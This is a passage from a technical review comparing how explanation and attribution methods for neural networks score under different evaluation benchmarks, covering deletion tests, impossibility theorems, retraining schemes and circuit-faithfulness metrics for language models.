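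*You* acknowledges that M is closely aligned with IDSDS. By the same reasoning, DECAF is more closely aligned with IDSDS than KernelSHAP is, and DECAF's lead over RISE and Integrated Gradients on IDSDS is partly due to its greater access to the target.

### Part removal on PartImageNet

PartImageNet consists of photographs with outlines of meaningful parts. The target is the effect of removing each part with an operator that the attribution methods didn't use.

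| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LIME on parts | 0.478 |
| Occlusion of parts | 0.477 |
| Exact Shapley values of parts | 0.433 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.426 |
| Endpoint M | 0.364 |
| DECAF-9 | 0.363 |
| RISE | 0.299 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.289 |

Occlusion of parts scores 0.044 higher than the exact Shapley values, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. The three-part bird shows the same pattern. The target involves removing one part at a time, so a method that does the same has an advantage over one that averages over all combinations. Replacing the exact Shapley values with KernelSHAP's estimate lowers the score by only 0.007, so sampling error matters much less here than which quantity the method estimates.

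LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for random subsets of an image's parts and gives more weight to subsets close to the complete image. This weighting probably explains why LIME does as well as Occlusion.

If M and Occlusion of parts removed the parts in the same way, they would differ only in the sign, and discarding the sign would account for the whole gap of 0.113.

You treats PartImageNet as a boundary case and leaves it out of the main comparison because part-removal methods align so closely with its target. This is a reasonable description of the benchmark, but the same reasoning would also exclude IDSDS, where DECAF deletes the benchmark's own patches.

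### Signed and absolute attributions

Whether an attribution should keep its sign also depends on how much of the image the test deletes. The incremental-deletion test removes patches cumulatively in order of attribution and measures how the output changes. Hesse and colleagues ran it in 32 steps on ResNet-50 and compared it with two single-deletion tests, one on the fine-tuned network (IDSDS) and one on the ordinary network. The table shows how much each score changed when they replaced signed attributions with their absolute values.

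| Method | IDSDS | Single deletion, ordinary network | Incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, noise reference | −0.130 | −0.052 | +0.075 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | −0.085 | −0.034 | +0.102 |
| Input×Gradient | +0.033 | +0.090 | +0.118 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | +0.024 | +0.074 | +0.062 |
| Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad | +0.070 | +0.161 | +0.086 |

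Taking absolute values of the attributions improves every method's results on incremental deletion. On single deletion, it worsens results for the two methods that do best with signed attributions and improves them for the three weaker methods, whose signs may be mostly noise. Fine-tuning doesn't explain this difference, because single deletion gives the same pattern on the ordinary network.

In incremental deletion, the researcher usually computes one map for the complete image and uses it for every deletion step. By the last steps, most of the image that the map describes has been deleted. Hesse and colleagues therefore tried a second version that computes a new map after every step, so that the map and the tested image never differ by more than a small deletion. With this version, signed Integrated Gradients and signed Input×Gradient became the best methods in the comparison.

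They tentatively suggest that the sign matters more when the change to the image is small and the magnitude matters more when it is large. To see how this could happen, suppose a network's output is 4 with patches A and B both visible, 3 with only A, 5 with only B, and 0 with neither. Deleting A from the complete image raises the output from 4 to 5, so a correct signed map gives A a negative value. Once B is gone, deleting A lowers the output from 3 to 0. The original map's sign for A is now wrong, but the network still responds to A. A new map computed after B is deleted would have the right sign.

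The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deletion size, because computing a new map at every step also gives the method new information. Keeping one map and deleting 1, 2, 4 or 8 random patches at once would be a more direct test. If the explanation is right, the advantage of signed attributions should shrink steadily as more patches are deleted at once.

It does fit the results for M and DECAF. Both rank patches by unsigned numbers, and the IDSDS target comes from small deletions, for which the sign appears to matter most.

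### No linear explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods, including Occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model g to the network f around an input x₀:

g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. The distribution of ξ is the method's neighbourhood. Occlusion changes one feature at a time, KernelSHAP changes random subsets of features, and Integrated Gradients fades the input by a random amount. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this description.

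In their "no free lunch" theorem, d is the largest error that the best linear model makes on any input. However well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, its worst error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. To prove this, they take an input where the explanation's error is at least d and build a neighbourhood that contains it.

The three-part bird shows the same thing. Adding up attributions gives a prediction of how far the score falls when several parts go.

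| Parts removed | Actual fall | Predicted from single deletions | Predicted from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Tail | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Beak and tail | 7 | 4 | 7 |

No pair of numbers for the beak and the tail matches all three rows. The best compromise is 4 for the beak and 2 for the tail, which is off by 1 in each row.

Han and colleagues also tested this on a small neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 measurements per country. They altered the features each method ranked least important and checked how little the prediction changed. Occlusion, KernelSHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did best when the researchers set those features to zero. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the researchers added random noise instead.

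The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be one nobody would use in a test. The theorem also concerns the size of errors, whereas single-deletion benchmarks score rankings, so an attribution that doubles every effect has large errors but a perfect rank correlation.

It also doesn't apply when the model is itself linear, because d is then zero, but methods can still disagree in that case. If the output is 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5), the gradients are 2 and 1, while setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the output by 2 and 5. Han and colleagues recommend gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous inputs because these methods recover the model's weights. Weight times input scores higher on a deletion benchmark, so the recommendation doesn't predict which method will score best on it.

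### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near an input, for example whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the predicted chance of a loan. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the reference.
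- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. For such methods, any rule for deciding between two local behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the probabilities of a correct decision when the model has the first or the second behaviour, in the worst case over all models of each kind. Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

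Suppose a model has a single feature, the input is 1 and the reference is 0. The model's output at 1 is 2, and the output rises around that point. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The attribution is therefore 2 if the model outputs 0 at the reference, and −3 if it outputs 5 there. The attribution changes sign even though the model behaves the same way near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution value and any local behaviour, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both.

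The plain gradient doesn't depend on a reference. For small enough changes, it can show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a very simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the local slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

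These results don't mean that scores on deletion benchmarks must be at chance. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, while IDSDS deletes a sixteenth of the picture. The theorem also requires the reference to lie outside the range of changes under study. That condition fails when a benchmark sets a patch to zero and Integrated Gradients uses zero as its reference, because the deleted value is the reference value. The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as single deletion. For the three-part bird, the single-deletion effects add up to 6, but the score rises by 9 between a bird with no parts and one with all three.

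Other impossibility results use different standards. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees. The positive result for gradients in Bilodeau and colleagues is consistent with this because it concerns only the model's behavior very close to one input.

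*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when models that fit the data equally well rely on different features. FunnyBirds and IDSDS score attributions against one network at a time, so they don't require a ranking that holds for all equally good models. The theorem matters more to someone who wants to use a model to learn about its data.

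### Measuring the target directly

None of these theorems prevents a researcher from answering a precise question by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test for whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. The test tries n random changes and reports sensitivity if any of them moves the output. It never raises a false alarm, and if the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, it detects a sensitive model with probability of at least

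1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs of the model are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels require roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

Single deletion takes much less compute because it makes only one change per part. With 16 patches, 17 runs of the network give the entire IDSDS target for an image, whereas KernelSHAP used 512 runs and reached a correlation of 0.447. Someone who only needs to know what happens when each patch turns grey can measure that directly, without an attribution method.

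## How far rankings carry over between protocols, models and datasets

Two benchmarks can give different results for the same attribution methods in several ways. The scores may all shift while the ranking stays the same, the ranking may change, or the methods may score so closely that their ranking is mostly noise. Real changes in ranking matter most to someone choosing a method, but published comparisons don't always distinguish them from the other cases.

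### Four protocols on the same methods

Hesse and colleagues ran 19 attribution methods and variants on ResNet-50 under four protocols: IDSDS, the same single-deletion test without fine-tuning, incremental deletion, and single deletion on FunnyBirds. They report a rank correlation of 0.89 between the first two. Rank correlations for the other pairs can be calculated from their published scores, and the same calculation gives 0.90 for the pair they report.

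| | Single deletion, ordinary network | Incremental deletion | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDSDS | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Single deletion, ordinary network | | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Incremental deletion | | | 0.38 |

Fine-tuning lowers 17 of the 19 scores but leaves most of the order intact, except that Integrated Gradients with a noise reference replaces Grad-CAM as the top method. Someone who will use only the top method therefore can't rely on a correlation of 0.9 over 19 methods, because the top method can still change.

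Incremental deletion ranks the methods very differently. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference comes first on FunnyBirds and fifth on IDSDS but 18th on incremental deletion, largely because that protocol penalises signed attributions.

Noise can't explain why the order of the methods changes between the single-deletion tests on ImageNet. For a random ranking of 16 patches, the correlation on one image has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the mean over 50,000 images has a standard error of only about 0.001. The order also hardly changes with the fine-tuning seed.

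FunnyBirds scores are noisier. Eight of the 19 methods score between 0.545 and 0.562, and retraining shifted the Integrated Gradients score on this network by 0.022, which is more than that whole range. The order of these eight methods is therefore close to arbitrary, and the true agreement between FunnyBirds and the ImageNet tests may be higher than the table shows.

The same caution applies to Integrated Gradients, whose best reference image differs between datasets. Random noise beats zero by 0.059 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error, but zero beats random noise by only 0.025 on FunnyBirds. The FunnyBirds result is much less secure, even though some of the sampling error cancels because both versions ran on the same network and images. You's reruns reuse the released networks, so they don't test whether the reversal would hold after retraining.

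Hesse and colleagues describe the order of methods on IDSDS as fairly stable across VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and across patch counts and fill values. The best method still varies. Grad-CAM and a close variant tend to lead on networks where scores are high, and Integrated Gradients on those where scores are low.

### How the fill value favours particular methods

One way to score incremental deletion is to add up the model's output after each step, so that a lower total is better. Insertion starts from a canvas that contains only the fill and adds the most important pixels first, so a higher total is better.

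*Back to the Baseline* compares 11 fills for both tests on a ResNet-50, using 14,000 explanations. Under deletion, the ranking of methods changes greatly with the fill.

This can happen even with a linear model, such as the earlier example with output 2x₁ + x₂ and input (1, 5). The plain gradient ranks x₁ first, while Input×Gradient ranks x₂ first. The table gives the deletion total for each order.

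| What happens to a removed feature | x₁ first (gradient) | x₂ first (Input×Gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Lowered by 0.5 | 6 + 5.5 = 11.5 | 6.5 + 5.5 = 12 |
| Raised by 0.5 | 8 + 8.5 = 16.5 | 7.5 + 8.5 = 16 |

Input×Gradient scores best when removed inputs are replaced with zeros. The paper proves this for every linear model and shows that, on these models, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE give the same order as Input×Gradient.

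The paper also claims that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1, but the proof has a sign error. Such noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, as in the last row, so disturbing the feature with the largest weight first gives the highest, and therefore worst, total. The plain gradient would be optimal if the noise lowered each feature by 0.5 on average. The paper's main point, that in general no method is best under both fills, still holds because the best order depends on weight times value with a zero fill and on the weights alone with added noise.

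Insertion gave a more stable ranking on ResNet-50 but a slightly less stable one on a vision transformer. About 80% of the insertion score came from altered images that were very unusual to the network, as measured by the distance between their internal features and those of the nearest training image. The test may therefore mostly reward methods that quickly turn an unusual image back into something like a photograph, which weakens the support for insertion.

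Unfamiliar images probably cause much of the instability in deletion as well, since the fill hardly matters in IDSDS, where fine-tuning makes it familiar to the model. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Hesse and colleagues tried only three fills and removed only one patch at a time. Fine-tuning can't completely remove the fill's effect, because the fill matters even for a linear model, which has no training distribution and therefore no unfamiliar inputs.

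A good fill should remove information without making the image look strange, but the fills tested in *Back to the Baseline* tend to achieve only one of these. Inpainting can also add to the evidence a network uses. For example, if the network recognises huskies by the snow around them, an inpainting program replaces both the snow and the dog with snow.

The paper proposes a separate fill for each network, an image optimised so that the network's last layer receives only zeros. This fill removes more information than other fills that make the image equally strange. That makes it a reasonable candidate, but doesn't establish that it ranks methods more accurately.

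Bluecher and colleagues got their consistent rankings with the symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. *Back to the Baseline* tested this measure with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods and found its rankings about as unstable as those from deletion or insertion alone. According to the paper, the earlier rankings were consistent because the tests lacked fills that remove a lot of information.

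### Six convolutional networks and four datasets

Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), tested whether rankings stay the same when the network, dataset or deletion order changes. They compared eight methods, including Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, on six convolutional networks and four datasets, which contain satellite images, food, scenes and the general photographs of ImageNet. For each method, they removed pixels in order of importance, starting with either the most or the least important, and recorded how fast accuracy fell.

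The study covers 13 combinations of network and dataset, each with both deletion orders, which gives 26 of 48 possible test cases. Duan and colleagues call a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Pairs of rankings | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Deletion order | 9 | 0 |

Both strong pairs in the first row compare ResNet-18 with Inception-v4 on food, once for each deletion order.

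The rankings agree far more often than they would by chance. With eight methods, two unrelated rankings correlate above 0.8 only about once in a hundred times, but 5 of the 18 pairs here do. Rankings that correlate at 0.7 also have a lot in common, even though they are listed as failures in the table.

Some of the changes in ranking could come from methods that are nearly tied. To check how stable rankings are when the model changes little, Duan and colleagues compared them across several checkpoints from one training run of ResNet-18 on satellite images. The final ranking differed by a single change from the rankings at epochs 100 and 150, and by slightly more from the ranking at epoch 50. Near-ties therefore probably don't explain most of the disagreement between networks. A second network trained from scratch would be a harder test, because checkpoints from one run are closely related.

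ROAD, a 2022 protocol, fills removed pixels with noisy estimates so that the shape of the removed region reveals less about the class. Its designers tested it on two datasets with two ResNets and found that it made the two deletion orders agree. Duan and colleagues also applied it to four of their own test cases and found no strong correlation between the results of any two, even where only the deletion order differed.

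Their own solution, Meta-Rank, combines all 26 rankings. If P is the share of test cases in which method p beats method q, the scores κ should satisfy

κₚ − κ_q = log( P / (1 − P) )

for every pair of methods. (If one method wins every case, the logarithm is infinite, so the formula needs a correction there.) Input×Gradient comes first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, an early method that projects activations back to the pixels, is last with −3.97.

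The formula also shows how close the leaders are. The difference of 0.25 between Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients means that Input×Gradient would win 56% of the time, or in about 15 of the 26 cases. It would beat DeepLIFT in about 20.

Other work doesn't support the top of the Meta-Rank leaderboard. Input×Gradient came last of the 19 entries when Hesse and colleagues ran incremental deletion on ResNet-50. The two studies rank the three methods they share in exactly opposite orders. Meta-Rank puts Input×Gradient first, then Integrated Gradients, then the plain gradient, while Hesse and colleagues report scores of 0.124, 0.162 and 0.196 for them, respectively (higher is better). The networks and test details differ, but Meta-Rank's averaging over many settings was meant to make its ranking less sensitive to such differences.

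### From convolutional networks to transformers

Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers because most of the methods were designed for convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on ResNet-50, the standard transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer networks that modify or restrict the transformer's attention. Eleven of the methods run on all eight networks.

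The main comparison uses the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-rated pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel succeeds about 59% of the time. The mean rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the larger of two networks that use linear attention, a simplified form of attention.

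For each metric, Nishankar and colleagues also report a Friedman test of whether methods keep similar ranks across networks. With 11 methods and eight networks, the mean rank correlation is (χ²/10 − 1)/7, where χ² is the test statistic. For the pointing game, this formula also gives 0.35.

| Metric | What it measures | Mean rank correlation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | How concentrated the map is | 0.74 |
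| Max-sensitivity | How much the map changes after small changes to the image | 0.38 |
| Pointing game | Whether the highest-rated pixel is near the object | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Whether attributions match output changes as features go in steps | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match output changes for random sets of pixels | −0.02 |

The ranking of methods is most stable for sparseness, which Nishankar and colleagues don't regard as a measure of quality because it partly reflects how coarse a method's map is. The ranking is least stable for the two faithfulness metrics, which are closest to the deletion benchmarks. The benchmark takes the absolute value of every attribution before scoring, so these two results don't apply to signed attributions.

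In the pointing game, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ cause much of the disagreement between networks' rankings. They score 0.98 and 0.97 on ResNet-50, but 0.55 and 0.56 on EfficientViT-B2. The order of the other nine methods carries over fairly well. When only those nine are ranked, the rank correlation between the two networks rises from 0.17 to 0.87, and the mean over all pairs of networks rises from 0.35 to about 0.60.

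Grad-CAM relies on each cell of the last feature map corresponding to one area of the image. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that EfficientViT's linear attention breaks this link by mixing information from the whole image into every cell. In line with this, they found that EfficientViT's last feature map varied only about half as much from place to place as that of Swin, a transformer whose attention works within local windows.

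The results may be noisier than expected from the stated 1,000 images. For five of the eight networks, 53 of the 55 pointing-game scores are multiples of 0.02. With 1,000 images, only about half of the scores should be, whereas with 50 images all of them would be.

The faithfulness correlations support the same conclusion. Their standard deviation across images is about 0.23. If no method were informative, means over 1,000 images would scatter around zero by about 0.007, and means over 50 images by about 0.033. The reported means on the same five networks scatter by about 0.036.

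The simplest explanation is that many of these scores come from 50 images, so 0.90 and 0.92 differ by a single image. It would also be too early to conclude that faithfulness correlation can't separate the methods, since a larger run might. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2 is much too large for the small sample to explain.

The ranking of methods also depends on how the test measures location. Nishankar and colleagues calculated the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the exact outline of the object. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60 on three networks where its pointing-game score was perfect. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Neither measure tests whether the network used the object.

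On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM had a max-sensitivity of 1.94 with a standard software library and 0.27 with a short reimplementation that read a different layer's output. The reimplementation would have failed a reproduction check against the library's score, but Grad-CAM++ was far less stable than Grad-CAM in both runs, so the ranking of the two methods did not change.

### Removing pixels and retraining

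ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", was an early attempt to stop unfamiliar images from affecting the score. It removes the pixels that an attribution method rates highest, retrains a network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than after removing random pixels.

Hooker and colleagues reported in 2019 that many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal. Later work suggests that the test itself caused much of these poor results.

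Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because the retrained network can learn to use different parts of the image. For example, a network might recognise a bird by its beak and ignore an equally distinctive tail. A correct attribution map would mark only the beak. When ROAR removes the beak and retrains the network, the new network learns to use the tail and stays accurate, so the correct map gets a poor score. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that ROAR tests which pixels are informative in the data, rather than which ones the original network used.

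Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), found a second problem. They first reproduced the surprising result on three small datasets: removing 90% of the pixels according to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients left more accurate networks than removing 90% at random.

The cause they identify is the sign of the attributions. In a picture of a wolf, for example, the ears may get negative values because they are even stronger evidence for "husky". ROAR removes pixels from the highest value downwards, so the ears are among the last removed. The new network then learns to recognise wolves by their ears. Ranking pixels by absolute value avoids this, and in one example it brought accuracy to 6% below the level reached with random removal.

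Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-rated pixels and remove the rest, so that a good method leads to high accuracy. They also fine-tune only the network's last layer instead of retraining the whole network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs, this takes about a hundredth of the computation. It also addresses part of Gevaert and colleagues' objection, since the other layers remain the same as in the network under test.

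The final score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the most important pixels and one for removing them. A higher score is better.

| Network and dataset | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
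| Swin, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Integrated Gradients clearly leads on the four convolutional networks but does little better than chance on Swin. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel along the method's path, and that the gradient may be nearly flat along most of it. The function (x₁ − x₂)² gives an example of such cancellation. Its output stays at zero along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features get zero attribution, even though setting either back to 0 would change the output to 1.

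The critique explains ROAR's results well, but the case for the replacement is weaker. Cai and colleagues expected from theory that Integrated Gradients would win on the small datasets, and they count its win there as evidence for their test. The test also removes pixels by setting them to the reference value that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage. And the shape of the kept region can still reveal the class, so the test could reward a method for tracing outlines.

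Whether combining Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad raises or lowers the score depends on the type of test. On ResNet-50, the combination raised Cai and colleagues' score from 21.5 to 30.1 but lowered IDSDS from 0.196 to 0.049. It also raised the score on Hesse and colleagues' incremental deletion test, which involves no retraining, from 0.162 to 0.224. The implementations may differ, but the disagreement seems to depend more on whether a test removes many pixels or one patch than on whether the network adapts to the removal.

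### What to do about conflicting rankings

Studies have reported disagreement between benchmarks since at least 2020, when Tomsett and colleagues showed that scores depend strongly on the fill value and the order of removal, and that metrics with the same stated purpose seem to measure different properties. Gevaert and colleagues extended this in 2022 to more metrics and to eight datasets. They also found that DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that needs more computation but has a stronger theoretical basis, doesn't necessarily outperform it. The later studies confirm the disagreement on larger networks and transformers, and show that its size varies greatly, from almost none between fills after fine-tuning to almost no consistent ranking under some faithfulness metrics.

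Averaging ranks across settings, as Meta-Rank does, protects against papers that report only the setting where their own method wins, but the result depends on which settings are averaged. Ten of Meta-Rank's 26 test cases use satellite images and none use transformers, so the leaderboard is a poor guide for someone with a transformer trained on medical scans.

An average can also hide a serious failure. A method that ranked first on seven networks and last of 11 on the eighth would have a mean rank of 2.25, better than the 2.94 that SmoothGrad achieved as the best method in Nishankar and colleagues' pointing game. The method would still be the wrong choice for the eighth network. A leaderboard should at least give each method's worst rank next to its average.

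Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a benchmark for each use case, on the network and data in question. A single-deletion test with a similar cover is the natural choice for learning what happens when something covers a small area. A test that keeps the highest-rated pixels is better for finding a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction. This approach is the most useful for someone with a definite question, but the results may not help anyone else. It also lets researchers pick the protocol that gives the answer they prefer, so they should choose the protocol before seeing any scores.

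A paper that proposes a general-purpose method is more informative if it reports several targets. Hesse and colleagues favour this because each protocol measures a slightly different stand-in for attribution quality, but the targets need to differ enough to be worth reporting. On the 19 entries, IDSDS and ordinary single deletion agree at 0.90, so doing well on both is hardly more evidence than doing well on one. Incremental deletion agrees with IDSDS at only 0.37, so adding it would reveal much more about where a method fails.

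Using several targets also gives methods more chances to win by luck, so each score needs an estimate of its noise. In Nishankar and colleagues' design, with 11 methods and eight networks, two methods must differ by 5.34 in mean rank for the difference to be statistically significant. On the pointing game, SmoothGrad is significantly better than only the plain gradient and Input×Gradient. The other eight methods don't differ significantly from it, so a table of results could list them as tied with SmoothGrad.

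## Attribution to model components, training data and source passages

Researchers also use attribution to identify which components of a language model produce a behaviour, which training examples shaped a prediction, and which passage supports a sentence a model wrote. Scores for these kinds of attribution also depend on the evaluation protocol, but on different details.

### Circuits and activation patching

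Each layer of a transformer language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them, that supposedly carries out one task. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI), for example completing "Anna and Tom were in the park, and Tom threw a ball to" with "Anna".

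Activation patching measures how much a component affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model on a sentence and on a version with different names, then reruns it on the original sentence with the component's output replaced by its output from the second run. The effect is the change in the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the incorrect one.

Patching every connection separately takes one run for each, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

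effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here a and a′ are the component's activations in the original and altered runs, and m is the logit difference. This method is close to Input×Gradient, but it uses an internal activation instead of a pixel and takes the altered sentence as the reference. It can fail for the same reason as Input×Gradient, so some versions average the gradient over several steps, as Integrated Gradients does.

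### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

To test a circuit, researchers disable (ablate) everything outside it and measure what percentage of the full model's logit difference remains. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported 87% faithfulness for an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit they had found by hand in GPT-2.

There are many ways to ablate a component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same combination of choices. It then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test.

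| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Insert activations from one altered sentence instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the activations over more altered sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

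Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it that way, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

The last row of the table changes only the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the full model's logit for the right name is only slightly higher than for the wrong one, the percentage for that sentence can be very large, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands.

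The score of a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays depends on which activations are inserted. Replacing every activation with its average reduces the model to chance accuracy, about a third. Replacing them all with activations from an athlete in a different sport means the model is never right, because those activations carry the wrong answer. The two tests have different baseline accuracies, so their scores aren't comparable.

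Miller and colleagues averaged over a different set of altered sentences than the original study did, so these experiments are not a strict reproduction check. They show that one circuit's score can change a lot, but they don't compare how several discovery methods rank.

Even when the program a model implements is known, which components belong in the circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from short programs. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero removes that information, so the connection must be included in the circuit. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so under this method the connection can be left out.

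An earlier study used the first answer key to test three discovery methods that rely on the second kind of ablation, and none recovered the full circuit. All three recovered it perfectly when they worked on connections and were scored against the matching key, so the low scores came largely from the mismatch between answer key and ablation.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed most of these choices in a public benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers IOI, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on four language models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1 8B. Every input comes with a fixed altered version, which supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness is

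f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and computes two scores from the curve:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where k is the share of connections kept. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so 0 is best.

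Random circuits get a CMD of about 0.7, as we would expect if a circuit did nothing until it contained more than half of the connections. The benchmark tests no size between 50% and 100% and draws a straight line between the scores at those two sizes, so such a circuit gets a CMD of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25.

The next table compares methods on Llama-3.1, using multiple-choice questions about colours. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark competition that produced most of the scores. The CMD scores for the two node methods come from Mueller and colleagues.

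| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Node attribution patching | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| Edge selection with bootstrapping | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients on inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.79 | 0.13 |
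| Edge attribution patching, average activations | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The three best methods by CPR are the three worst by CMD. The private test set for this task has only 50 questions, so small score gaps are weak evidence of a real difference, but the reversal is too large to be explained by near-ties.

The two scores can't come from the same circuits. CPR is the average faithfulness over all sizes, so a CPR of 1.87 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 0.87, yet the CMD, which measures that distance, is 0.33. Most likely the evaluation builds one series of circuits from the highest signed scores and another from the largest absolute scores. A method may therefore do well on both measures without producing any single circuit that does well on both.

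The benchmark favours methods that use the same ablation as its evaluation. On IOI with GPT-2, edge attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 (lower is better) when it uses activations from the altered sentences and 0.29 when it uses average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the first version is closer to the evaluation procedure.

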